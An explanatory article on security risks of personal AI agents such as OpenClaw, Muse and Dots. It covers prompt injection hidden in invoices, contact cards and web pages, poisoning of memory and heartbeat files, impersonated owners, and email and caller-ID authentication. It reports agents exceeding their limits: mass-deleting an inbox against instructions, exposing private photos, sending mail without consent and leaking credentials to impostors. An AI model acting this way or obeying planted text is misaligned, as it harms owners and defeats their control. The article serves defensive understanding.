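# Personal AI agents with access to email, payments and the telephone: security risks and self-updating instructions

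## How a personal agent reads, remembers and acts

A personal AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that acts for one person through that person's own accounts. It can read the owner's email, move calendar appointments, fill in forms on websites, pay for things and, in some products, telephone a restaurant to book a table. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a question, it also works while its owner is busy or asleep, and it may start on something the owner never mentioned that day. Most of its security problems arise because it has roughly the access a human assistant would need and spends much of its time reading text that strangers wrote.

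### The products and who uses them

OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot and briefly Moltbot, came out in November 2025 and made personal AI agents popular. It is open source and usually runs on the owner's own computer, and the owner chooses which company's language model it uses. Krebs on Security (2026) described it as most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life: inbox, calendar, files, browser, and chat apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. It is unclear how many people run it. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 330,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts OpenClaw's code, but stars are bookmarks, and many people bookmark software without installing it.

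Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026) describes it as modelled on OpenClaw, with access to email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and smart-home apps. It runs on a separate virtual computer in Meta's cloud. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the owner decides which apps to connect and whether Muse may send mail or only read it. Muse pays with single-use card numbers and checks with the owner before it sends an email or buys something. A second program, the Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet.

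Muse also has the best-documented user numbers. According to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Meta's chief executive said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse, a quarter of them used it daily, and the average purchase was over $200. Setting up an agent doesn't mean using it regularly. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal data showing that, around the start of October, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way.

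OpenAI released its agents, called Dots, to subscribers on its more expensive plans at the end of September 2026, and extended them to the $20-a-month Plus plan on 2 December. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that a Dot can connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, including Gmail, Google Drive and Slack. It can sign in to websites with the owner's saved passwords, and Plus subscribers in the US can authorise purchases through it. The totals OpenAI gave, 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying subscribers, are for ChatGPT as a whole, so it is hard to estimate from them how many people run a Dot.

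Instinct, from the San Francisco startup Spear Street Technology, is still open only by invitation or waiting list. The owner texts or phones it, and it can phone businesses. It requests the most intimate access of the four. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* lists email, messages, calendars, audio, location and the contents of the screen. Testers reported that Instinct kept and summarised emails after they had revoked its access, and that in one case it sent an email without consent. The only user figure is more than 100,000 within weeks of the invitation-only release in summer 2026, from the data firm Dealroom as cited in Lebanon24's *من شركة ناشئة إلى تقييم 10 مليارات دولار.. ما قصة إنستنت؟*. The company had published no updated total by 22 November.

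An agent's access depends on the services it connects to as well as on its owner. The Paypers reported in October that JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents from acting in its retail customers' accounts. An agent can still read a balance through a data connector, but it cannot send money or pay a bill.

### One turn of the loop

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It can also take in images and sound, once the software has converted them into the same internal form. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so the software around it does that. The agent is the model and this software working together in a loop.

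Suppose an owner has told an agent to handle routine mail, and a plumber writes to ask whether Tuesday's visit can move to Thursday.

1. The software fetches the email and puts its text into the model's context window, which is the text the model has before it when it produces its next output. The window already holds the agent's standing instructions, the owner's request, the conversation so far and a list of tools. A tool is a function the model can call to act, such as searching a calendar, sending an email or making a payment.
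2. The model processes all of this and produces an output. That can be a sentence for the owner. It can also be a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in the details: here, look up Thursday in the calendar.
3. The software recognises the tool call and carries it out, using the owner's login.
4. The calendar entries come back as text, and the software adds them to the context window. The model runs again on the longer text, and this time it might call the tool that replies to the plumber.

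The loop continues until the model writes a final message instead of making another tool call. A harder job, such as booking a holiday, may take hundreds of turns.

The model retains nothing between turns and works only from what is in its context window. A sentence that enters the window at step 1 remains there at every later step, and can affect decisions unrelated to the email it came in. The software that holds the logins gives the agent its ability to act. Meta hides passwords and card details from Muse's model, which can use them without seeing them. That should stop the model from leaking a password, but the model can still misuse the account that the password opens.

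### Why a stranger's text can work as an order

Ordinary software keeps commands and data separate. If an email contains the word "delete", a mail program displays the word without deleting anything. A language model has no such separation. It receives its owner's request and the text of an email as parts of a single sequence, and uses the whole sequence to determine what to do next.

Developers try to distinguish these sources by adding labels to the sequence that show which text came from the developer, the user or a tool, and by training the model to give each a different weight. But the labels are themselves part of the sequence, and the model follows them only because of its training, with no separate mechanism to enforce them. Wang and colleagues cite work in which text made to resemble such labels blurred the line between a user's instructions and a tool's output. Muse had a similar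 problem. According to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*, Meta paid a researcher $90,000 for showing that a web page could imitate messages from Muse's browsing tool and get the agent to do things its safeguards should have blocked.

Untrusted content is security researchers' term for text, sound or images that reach the agent from anyone other than its owner. In a prompt injection, someone places commands in untrusted content and the model follows them. Many papers call this "indirect" prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the agent, but leaves the text where the agent will find it, in an email, a shared document or a web page. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* explains that the attacker doesn't need to break into an account or install anything.

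The plumber's email is a request, and the owner wanted the agent to act on it. An agent that ignored every request in incoming mail would be safe from prompt injection but not much use as an assistant. The model therefore has to judge which requests from strangers fall within what the owner meant, and an attacker can try to manipulate that judgement.

The owner's instructions are also only text, and the model can fail to follow them even without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it mass-delete messages in her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Khaleej Times reported that, shortly before Muse's launch, Meta employees described an agent that bypassed its restrictions and exposed someone's private iCloud photos after being asked to identify the toys in pictures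 of a child's birthday party.

### The lethal trifecta

A hostile email can trick an agent into leaking data if the agent meets three conditions, which the software developer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: it has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, because the attacker needs data to steal, a way to give the agent instructions, and a way to get the data out. The security company Sophos points out that when all three are present, the planted instructions run with the user's privileges and the user never sees the attack.

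For a personal agent, a single email account can meet all three conditions of the test. The inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the agent can send from it. Giving Muse permission to read mail but not send it removes one way for private data to leave, though an agent with a web browser has others.

Willison's version is about data theft. An agent that wipes a folder or buys the wrong thing has done harm even if no secret leaves the machine. For that reason the security company Irregular, in Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, restates the three conditions more broadly:

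- **Authority:** the agent can reach privileged systems or sensitive resources, or can do things in its owner's name.
- **Exposure:** it takes in text that an attacker can influence, and that text can steer its decisions or persist into later runs.
- **Action:** it can cause effects outside itself, some of them irreversible.

The broader version suits personal agents better because spending money is one of the things people want them to do. But it describes almost every useful personal agent, so it does little to separate the risky ones from the rest. Neither version estimates how often attacks succeed, which depends on the model, the attack and what the surrounding software permits.

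### What the agent keeps between sessions

With only a context window, an agent would start every session without any information about its owner. Agents therefore have persistent state, meaning files and stored memories that the software loads into later sessions. OpenClaw's persistent state is easy to inspect because it is mostly text files in a folder. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the layout in the version of 24 January 2026.

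| File | What it holds |
|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Instructions on how the agent should behave |
| SOUL.md | The agent's persona |
| USER.md | Facts about the owner |
| MEMORY.md | Long-term knowledge the agent has gathered |
| HEARTBEAT.md | Tasks to check on a timer |

Two other files cover the agent's name and its tool settings, and a folder of daily notes is stored alongside MEMORY.md. When a session starts, the software copies the instruction files into the part of the context window that holds standing instructions. The agent can also edit these files. If an owner says "always answer my sister the same day", the agent may write this down and follow it from then on. This is convenient, but the agent can also use the same editing tool to save a sentence that came from a stranger's email.

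Some of this writing happens without any request. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, OpenClaw summarizes the older part. Depending on the settings, a language model first chooses which parts of the session to save to long-term memory. A note made this way can record a claim without its source, so "use version 3" would look the same in the file whether it came from the owner or a stranger.

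Owners' control over what their agents remember varies by product. An OpenClaw user can open MEMORY.md and delete a line. Meta lets people tell Muse to forget specific things. According to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, as of December 2026 a Dot's owner can ask it not to use a piece of information but cannot delete individual memories, and can clear what it has retained only by deleting the whole Dot.

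Skills also persist. A skill is an installable package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that extends what an agent can do. Wang and colleagues divide a skill into a description that helps the agent decide when to use it, the instructions, and supporting material such as templates or programs to run. OpenClaw users can install skills that other people have published. Muse's engineers wrote a skill for each service it connects to, and Sheasha (2026) says in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Muse can also write its own connectors and "edits itself". Installing someone else's skill is unusual from a security point of view because the owner knowingly gives the agent a stranger's instructions to follow.

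### The heartbeat

OpenClaw uses a timer, called a heartbeat, to start the agent on standing tasks without a message from its owner. This lets the agent notice, for example, that a flight has changed. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the timer fires every 30 minutes by default (48 times a day), or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login.

In the version that Zhang and colleagues examined, each run was an ordinary turn of the loop. The software sent the model a fixed prompt, which the model handled much like a message from the owner. It read HEARTBEAT.md, checked whatever the file listed (a mailbox, a news feed, a chat group) and called tools if something needed doing. This all happened in the main session, where the owner also chats with the agent. That is a reasonable product choice, because information about what the owner is busy with helps the agent judge what is worth an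 interruption.

The owner's chat window did not show the prompt, the tool calls or their results. If the model found nothing that needed attention, it replied with a set phrase, which the software recognised and withheld. Only explicit alerts were meant to reach the owner. OpenClaw's documentation gives "none" as the default destination for heartbeat messages, so it seems an owner has to choose a destination before any alerts arrive. An email that the agent read at three in the morning could therefore still be in the context window when the owner asked for advice at nine, with no sign of it on the screen.

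OpenClaw's developers have since changed parts of this. A fix proposed on 16 February 2026 would remove from the session's transcript any runs that found nothing, and the current documentation describes markers that distinguish heartbeats from other events. Zhang and colleagues argue that the proposed fix leaves the main risk in place, because background reading and the owner's conversation still share a session. The documentation still lists the main session as the default.

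The agent can edit HEARTBEAT.md, which creates another danger. Irregular describes how a single hostile post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could be copied into the file. The agent would then treat the attacker's text as one of its owner's standing tasks and return to it at every heartbeat.

OpenAI was more cautious with Dots. According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, a Dot that does background research on its own initiative gets read-only tools, so it cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser. A new activity view shows the owner what the Dot is monitoring. The read-only tools limit what a background run can do directly, but the run still reads text from strangers, and its findings could influence a later step that can act.

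### Five different failures

An agent can go wrong at several points in this machinery, and a defence that works at one point may do nothing at another.

- An agent believes a false message when an email says, wrongly, that the owner's flight leaves at noon and the agent plans the day around it, although the email contains no order of any kind.
- An agent obeys a hidden command when a web page or document contains an instruction meant for it and it carries the instruction out as if the owner had asked.
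- An agent trusts a forged sender when someone writes or phones under the name of the plumber, or of the owner, and the agent takes the name as proof.
- An agent stores a bad instruction when it writes a mistaken or hostile order into its memory, its heartbeat file or a skill, so that later sessions begin with that order already in place.
- An agent passes an error on when it sends the wrong departure time to the owner's sister, or to another agent, and the recipient relies on it because of who it came from.

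## False statements and hidden commands in messages

Suppose an owner has told their agent to pay household bills as they arrive. After a plumber's visit on Thursday, the agent receives an emailed invoice for $240 and pays it. The invoice has the correct name, date and job, but a criminal wrote the email, and the money goes to the criminal's account.

The owner wanted invoices paid, and the agent paid this one for $240 because it believed a false statement that the account was the plumber's. This was a misreading, in which an agent takes a false statement as true, or an ambiguous one in the wrong sense, and acts on it. In an injection, the agent obeys a command that someone has placed in the message. People often confuse the two because both can start with the same email and lose the owner the same amount of money.

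Asking what the owner would want if everything in the message were true helps distinguish a misreading from an injection. If a criminal's fake invoice says a plumber has changed banks and the agent pays the new account, that is a misreading, because the owner would want the payment made if the claim were true. But no sensible owner would let even a genuine supplier decide whether the agent checks a new account before paying it, so an agent that skips the check because the invoice contains an order to do so has fallen for an injection.

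### The invoice with and without a hidden command

Now suppose the criminal adds a line of white text on the white background, instructing any AI system that reads the invoice to skip its usual checks on new accounts. An owner who opened the attachment would not see the line, but the agent would receive it with the rest of the text, because software that extracts text from a document usually discards the colour.

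Many proposed defences include a command filter, a program that scans incoming text for passages that look like orders to an AI system and flags or deletes them. Some filters match known phrases, while others use another language model to judge the text.

| | Invoice with a false account number | The same invoice plus a hidden command |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Reads the number as a fact. Finds a mismatch only if it looks up an earlier invoice. | Reads the hidden line too, and may obey it, ignore it or report it. |
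| Command filter | Flags nothing, because the only request is the ordinary one to pay. | May catch the hidden line. The false account number gets through. |
| Careful human | May remember a different account and ring the plumber. | Has the same chance of spotting the account number, but cannot see the hidden line. |

Even if a filter catches the hidden line, the agent still has a false invoice. A better filter wouldn't help, because plumbers do sometimes change banks, and a real notice could differ from the fraudulent one only in the account number. The evidence that distinguishes them is outside the message, in last year's invoice, the bank's record of who holds the account, or a call to a number the owner already has.

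In misread-email fraud, a criminal profits when a personal agent accepts a false statement in an email and acts on it. The email contains no command to the agent. The fraud works like false-invoice fraud, except that software reads the email instead of a person. Sender authentication, which checks where an email came from, stops some of this fraud, but not when the criminal has broken into the supposed sender's real mailbox. A false product claim on a shop's website can mislead an agent in the same way.

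The line between the two failures is not sharp, because attackers can replace a command with a false statement that may have the same effect. Instead of ordering the agent to skip its checks, the white text could state that the bank has already verified the account. An agent that believed this might decide to skip the checks, and the filter would have much less to detect. A defence that stops only commands therefore gives attackers a reason to use false statements instead.

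Software makers can fix some injection routes with an update, but false statements are harder to fix this way. The Hacker News (2026) covered two sets of tests on OpenClaw in June. Imperva, a security company, found a flaw in how the software passed on messages, which an update fixed. Varonis, another security company, found that the agent was vulnerable to phishing, meaning deceptive messages. According to The Hacker News, no patch fixes this vulnerability, and the remedy is to limit what the agent can do on its own.

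### Misreadings with no attacker

An agent can also misread an honest message, including one from its owner. The best-known example is an early 2026 story about an OpenClaw agent that misread its owner's reply and started a dispute with the insurer Lemonade. The evidence is thin. *Is OpenClaw Safe?* (Ferraro, 2025), a page published by the virtual-card company Privacy.com, says only that an unnamed user reported that an agent had accidentally started a dispute with an insurance company over a "misinterpreted response". It doesn't name the insurer or say whose response it was. The page's printed date, September 2025, must be wrong, because OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and the page discusses events from February 2026.

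*The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, by the actuary James Li, repeats the story and adds that the insurer reopened an investigation, which suggests the mistake may have helped the owner. But Li cites only Ferraro's page, which doesn't mention an investigation. Neither account names Lemonade or quotes the emails. The story therefore rests on one owner's word, retold by others. It is plausible, and a filter for hidden commands would have found nothing to block, but it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

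Better evidence comes from a controlled test in September 2026. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents were given errands in a simulated world of businesses and people who answer emails. Some instructions suggested sending a message but did not authorise it, such as "see what Dana thinks" about a draft the user had not approved. The correct response was to ask the simulated user, who was available to answer. Each task ran three times.

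The researchers gave three models the same tools and a one-sentence instruction to act for the user. When a request was ambiguous, the models should have stopped to ask before doing anything the user hadn't agreed to. GLM 5.3 Flash stayed within what the user had agreed to in 45% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 65% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%. Across the study's matched control tasks, where going ahead was correct, the same models went ahead 94% to 95% of the time.

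OpenClaw (version 2026.9.6) avoided violations in 74% of runs, and Fo, an assistant made by Wajo, did so in 94%. These figures cover all the traps tested on both products, including traps about private information. Olieslagers and colleagues work for Wajo, so the comparison between the two products deserves more caution than the figures for the three models. A language model played the user and made the wrong decision 11% of the time, but the researchers excluded the runs in which this changed a grade.

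Some of the mistakes in these tests were closer to prompt injection. A building manager on an email thread asked the assistant to contact a moving company, and the assistant started to do so without the user's approval. A vendor asked for a monthly reminder in the user's name, and the model with basic instructions often agreed. In both cases the assistant was taking instructions from someone other than its user, though the messages contained no hidden text and showed no sign of malice.

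### Tests of hidden commands

Researchers at the security company Cloudsine ran almost exactly the invoice attack described above. CNA's *What's an AI agent and should you let it pay your bills?* reports that in a simulated banking environment, an agent had to read an invoice, extract the payee, account and amount, and check that the payment looked legitimate. White text in such an invoice can instruct the agent to skip those checks. The team had not considered the system especially vulnerable, but the agent followed the hidden instructions and redirected the money. CNA doesn't give the test's date, the model or the number of attempts, so the result shows that the attack can work but not how often.

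Two other teams attacked AI assistants that banks offer their customers. In Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS*, a customer uploads an invoice with instructions hidden in white text and asks the assistant to add the payee, and the attacker takes over the customer's banking session. The attack relied partly on an ordinary web flaw: the chat window ran code that appeared in the assistant's reply. The hidden instructions steered what that reply contained. Blue41's researchers sent the target a transfer of €0.02 and put a command in the payment description, which the bank's assistant could later read as part of the customer's records.

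Salt Labs tested Manus, an AI agent connected to a Gmail account. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, the researchers first sent an email with a hidden command in plain language, and Manus warned the user about it. They concluded that Manus had begun to follow the command before a security mechanism recognised the action as dangerous and interrupted it.

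They then tried disguising the command, and after several attempts found an obscure form of computer code that worked. Manus decoded it, apparently just to read it, and in doing so ran it. Manus warned the user only afterwards. The code was a harmless demonstration. Salt Labs reported the problem through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works. TechRadar doesn't give the model or the number of attempts.

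Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes how commands can be hidden in contact cards and map locations shared through a chat app, which the software has to turn into text for the model. OpenClaw marked text from web pages as untrusted, but it pasted contact names and location labels straight into the prompt. A name can be very long, and the chat app displays only the beginning, so an owner who forwarded a contact to the agent would not see a command further along.

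The researchers used a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro and tried to make the agent download and run a harmless script. The attack failed when they hid the command in a picture. It succeeded when they placed a similar command in a contact's name, in a vCard (a standard file for contact details) and in the label of a map location. Imperva suggests that the model's training included many picture attacks but few through contact cards. This may be right, but the missing boundary could also explain the results, and the test doesn't show which explanation is correct.

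OpenClaw's developers changed this in version 2026.4.23, which sends contact names, vCard fields and location labels to the model separately, as untrusted data. The fix removes one source of confusion about where text came from, but the model still reads the text. Imperva also found similar handling of messages in other assistants.

An agent's response to such messages also depends on the model it runs on. In Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (February 2026), a journalist set OpenClaw to summarise unread mail every five minutes on a machine stocked with fake documents. The agent then received an email from an unknown address that openly requested bank details, with no hidden commands. Running on Qwen3, a small model on the journalist's own computer, the agent searched the documents folder and emailed a fake bank statement to the stranger.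 With GPT-4o mini, it complied just as readily. With GPT-5 nano, it read the financial documents but asked for confirmation before going further.

These were cheap models, and all of them were old by December 2026. Stronger models resist crude attacks better, but some attacks still worked on them at least until the middle of the year. In June, *BrokenClaw Part 7* (veganmosfet, 2026) reported that an email could make OpenClaw 2026.6.1, running Claude Opus 4.8, execute an attacker's code when the owner asked only for a summary. The attack took "a few tricks". Earlier parts of the series covered GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

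None of these tests gives an attack success rate for an email agent running on late-2026 models. They are demonstrations in which someone finds an attack that works and describes it. The September test by Olieslagers and colleagues covers newer models, but its 74% figure for OpenClaw combines several kinds of mistake, and the researchers leave tests of outsiders who try harder to mislead the agent for future work. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) reports that agents saved memories planted by email in more than half of cases, but this rate does not measure how often agents take harmful actions such as paying a false invoice.

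### Hidden commands on live websites

Demonstrations also don't show whether criminals use these attacks. In April 2026 Google reported on a search for hidden commands on the public web. Its researchers used Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each. They searched for phrases typical of known injections, used Gemini to assess whether each passage looked out of place and what its purpose was, then checked the results by hand.

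Most of the results from simple searches were harmless articles and teaching material about prompt injection. Command filters that match phrases have the same problem, and will flag a security newsletter as readily as an attack. Many of the real injections were pranks, such as instructions to make an AI assistant change its tone. Some site owners wanted to influence how AI systems summarised their pages or to promote their business over others, and some wanted to keep AI systems away. One owner tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading.

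Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data and some others that would delete the files on a user's machine. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google did not see significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the study doesn't give the underlying counts, so it is hard to judge how significant that growth is.

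The archive contains no private email and leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, so it is better evidence about agents that browse than about agents that read an inbox. The search also looked only for commands, so it would have missed a website that gave a false account number for a real company.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes another report from the same week, by the security company Forcepoint, that was also based on real websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a site's owner, a contributor or an outside attacker could add the instructions, so a reputable website can still carry a hostile comment.

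By July there was evidence of attempts to make money. Paganini (2026), in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, reports that the security company Zscaler had found two active campaigns that used hidden instructions to try to get AI agents to make payments or trust fake sites. One targeted AI coding assistants with a site made to look like documentation for a programming library. Somebody evidently thinks the attack is worth running, but the existence of the campaigns doesn't show how many agents have paid.

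### Is an agent more gullible than a person?

People fall for plain false invoices too, so an agent that does so at the same rate is arguably no worse in this respect than the owner it replaces. Both read the same text, and the owner may be tired or in a hurry. An agent could even do better if someone has set it up to compare the account number on each invoice with those on all earlier ones.

Hidden commands differ from false statements because people can't obey text they can't see. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes a test email that looked like a friendly invitation to coffee from "John" but also contained hidden text, fabricated turns of conversation and instructions inside an image, all meant to take over Anthropic's browser agent. A careful reader would have found nothing wrong with the visible message. Reading hidden text can also help an agent. Manus, for example, warned its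 user about a command the user would probably have missed.

Acting quickly is mostly a disadvantage for the agent. In the Android Authority test, the agent sent the fake bank statement about a minute after the stranger's email arrived. An owner might leave a bill until the weekend, and by then the real plumber may have sent the real invoice. Manus's warning came late, and telling the owner afterwards is of little use when the action can't be undone.

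The largest difference is probably scale. A criminal can install OpenClaw at home and practise in private until an email works, but can't do that with somebody's bookkeeper. The same email can then go to everyone who runs the same software. If it had an independent 1% chance of working on each agent, sending it to 100 agents would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. In reality many agents share a model, so the attempts are not independent. An email that fools one agent is more likely to fool the next, and one that fails may fail on nearly all of them.

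Repeatability also helps defenders. When OpenClaw's developers fixed the contact-card flaw, everyone who installed the update was protected, whereas the world's bookkeepers can't all be taught to spot a new trick overnight. This advantage is much smaller for fraud that relies on a misread email, because there may be no software flaw to fix.

A person also has more chances than an agent to notice something odd. The owner may remember that the plumber prefers cash, or hear from a neighbour about a fake invoice. An agent has only the information in its context window and whatever it looks up. In the tests by Olieslagers and colleagues, Fo decided to send much the same unrequested emails with its safety checks on as with them off. With the checks on, however, a separate check held the email back and the assistant asked the user, who could say no. This took up more of the user's attention. On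 the trust tasks, the simulated user replied to Fo 0.82 times per run, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 times for the models with basic instructions.

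## Forged senders, phone calls and one-time codes

Before an agent acts on an order, it has to establish who sent it, whether that person is entitled to give such an order, and whether the order originated with them. Between people who know each other, recognising the sender usually answers all three questions. If the owner's sister rings to ask for a lift from the station, the owner recognises her voice and has little reason to think the request was someone else's idea.

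An agent can't rely on the sender's address alone to decide whether to act on an email. Suppose an email from the address of the owner's sister asks for a scan of the owner's passport. She may really have sent it, although the owner never gave her any say over identity documents. Or the owner may have told the agent to send her whatever she wants, but a thief who has her laptop wrote the email. An agent that checked only the address would send the scan in both cases.

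Authentication checks who someone is, and authorisation checks what they are allowed to do. The systems built into email and the telephone do only authentication, and they authenticate a domain or a phone number rather than the person using it.

### What email authentication proves

The protocol that carries email dates from the early 1980s and lets a sender put any address in the From line. Three later standards limit this, all using records that the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publishes in the internet's public directory.

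- **SPF (Sender Policy Framework):** the domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the server delivering the message is on it. The check uses a return address in the delivery instructions, which readers rarely see and which can differ from the From line.
- **DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail):** the sending server adds a digital signature covering the text and some of the headers. A valid signature shows that someone with the domain's private key signed the message, and that nobody has changed the signed parts since.
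- **DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance):** a message passes if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the From line. The domain's owner also publishes a request about mail that fails: deliver it anyway, treat it as suspicious or reject it.

If a message from a gmail.com address passes authentication, it went through Google's servers, and it probably came from the account shown, because Google makes its users log in. The check doesn't cover the display name, the "Dan" or "Mum" in front of the address, because senders can type whatever they like there.

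The plumber's false invoice could reach the agent in four ways:

| How the email was sent | SPF and DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|
| **Spoofed domain:** a criminal puts the plumber's real address in the From line and sends from another server | SPF may pass for the criminal's own domain. There is no valid signature from the plumber's. | Fails |
| **Look-alike domain:** the criminal registers a domain one letter different from the plumber's | Both pass | Passes |
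| **Hijacked mailbox:** the criminal logs in to the plumber's real account | Both pass | Passes |
| **Honest forwarding:** the plumber forwards a "supplier's" message without noticing that it is hostile | Both pass | Passes |

Only the email with the spoofed domain fails authentication. The receiving server may well deliver it anyway if the plumber's domain has no DMARC record, or has one set to allow delivery of failing mail.

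The passes in the other three rows are all correct. The look-alike email did come from the look-alike domain, and an agent could catch it by comparing the address with the one on last year's invoice. That comparison doesn't help with a hijacked mailbox, because the attacker is using the real address. It doesn't help with a forwarded message either, because forwarding creates a new email that the plumber really did send, with someone else's text inside it.

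Genuine mail can also fail these checks. Mailing lists and automatic forwarding often break SPF because the message arrives from a server the original domain hasn't authorized. A mailing list that adds a footer can also break the DKIM signature. An agent that refused every message without a clean pass would therefore lose some genuine mail.

The agent may not receive the results. The receiving server normally records them in a header that mail programs hide, and they reach the model only if the software that fetches the mail passes that header on.

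### Tests with impostors

An impostor can fool an agent without forging an address. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* describes tests from June 2026 in which researchers connected an OpenClaw agent to a Gmail inbox full of invented business documents, using two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. An attacker posing as the team leader, Dan, wrote from an outside Gmail account, claimed there was an emergency and asked for access to a test system. The agent searched the mailbox, found cloud keys, database passwords and login details for internal machines, and sent them to the attacker in plain text.

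Another email, which didn't claim an emergency, said "Dan" was working from home and asked for that week's customer list. The agent sent a file on 247 fictional business customers, including their phone numbers and contract dates.

Mail sent from a real Gmail account normally passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC, so stricter email authentication probably wouldn't have helped. Dan's address was visibly not a company one. Varonis ran each test with two sets of standing instructions, the stricter of which required the agent to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests. The agent failed both tests under both sets. In the emergency case, it later wrote in its reasoning trace that it had broken the policy.

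The same agent was much better at spotting technical tricks. It investigated a malicious app that requested access through a genuine Google login page, and stopped before granting access. Extra instructions about unverified senders and urgent requests lowered the rate of successful attacks, but did not reliably stop the agent from giving away credentials. Varonis, which sells data-security products, doesn't give the OpenClaw version or the number of attempts, so it is hard to calculate a failure rate from these results.

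*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader set of attacks. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts and access to Discord, a group-chat service. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February, partway through the study.

One researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash detected that the account's permanent ID did not match the owner's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted the researcher as its owner. It followed orders to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and instructions,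 and give the researcher administrative access.

Ash had used an ID to catch an impostor in one conversation but failed to make the same check in the next. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions so that it has something fixed to check in every channel. They add that this works only on Discord, and that an agent on several services would need an equivalent for each.

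Another researcher later used the same disguise to make Ash send its whole mailing list an urgent warning about an invented person. Participants began asking about it within minutes. Authenticating the email would not have helped them, because it came from Ash's account, although the person who ordered it was only pretending to be Ash's owner.

Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded by using a new channel. The study shows that the attack can work, but it wasn't designed to measure how often it does.

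### Known senders who were not entitled to ask

Some of the worst leaks in the same study involved no impersonation of the owner. A researcher who was plainly not Ash's owner said time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, most unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine other people's emails. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number in an email, but disclosed the number when asked for the whole email.

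Better authentication would not have helped here, because the agents had already identified the people making requests as non-owners. They lacked a reliable rule about what other people could ask for. Shapira and colleagues observed that agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully, which is a poor rule for an assistant that anyone can email.

The two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, Doug and Mira, did better in a test where the forgery was crude. A researcher emailed them from the researcher's own address, claimed to be their owner, Andy, and warned that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents refused to go along with this, then asked for confirmation on Discord and treated Andy's reply there as proof.

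The agents reached the right answer, but their check would have given the same answer if a thief had controlled Andy's Discord account, because the thief would have sent the same reassuring reply. The agents also rejected every other proof the researcher offered, including a photograph. That was sensible with an impostor, but a real owner who had lost both accounts would have had no way to regain control.

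### Caller ID, cloned voices and transcripts

Caller ID has the same weakness as the From line. The caller's phone system supplies the number on the screen, and callers who use internet telephony can often set it to whatever they like.

Phone companies in the US and Canada use a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN to make this harder. The company where the call starts attaches a signed statement of the calling number, with one of three attestation levels:

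- **A (full):** the company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use this number.
- **B (partial):** the company knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use this number.
- **C (gateway):** the company is only passing the call on, often from abroad, and can't vouch for its source.

The company that delivers the call checks the signature. Calls that cross older parts of the telephone network can lose it, so a missing signature doesn't show that a call is fraudulent.

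A criminal who fakes the plumber's number should get a B, a C or no signature. But one who rents a number legitimately and then introduces himself as the plumber can get an A. So can someone who has stolen the plumber's phone or persuaded the phone company to move the number to a new SIM card. The real plumber also gets an A when calling in good faith to pass on a false account number from a fake supplier. As with email, the check catches the forged number but passes the other three cases, because an A describes the right to use a number and does not identify the person speaking.

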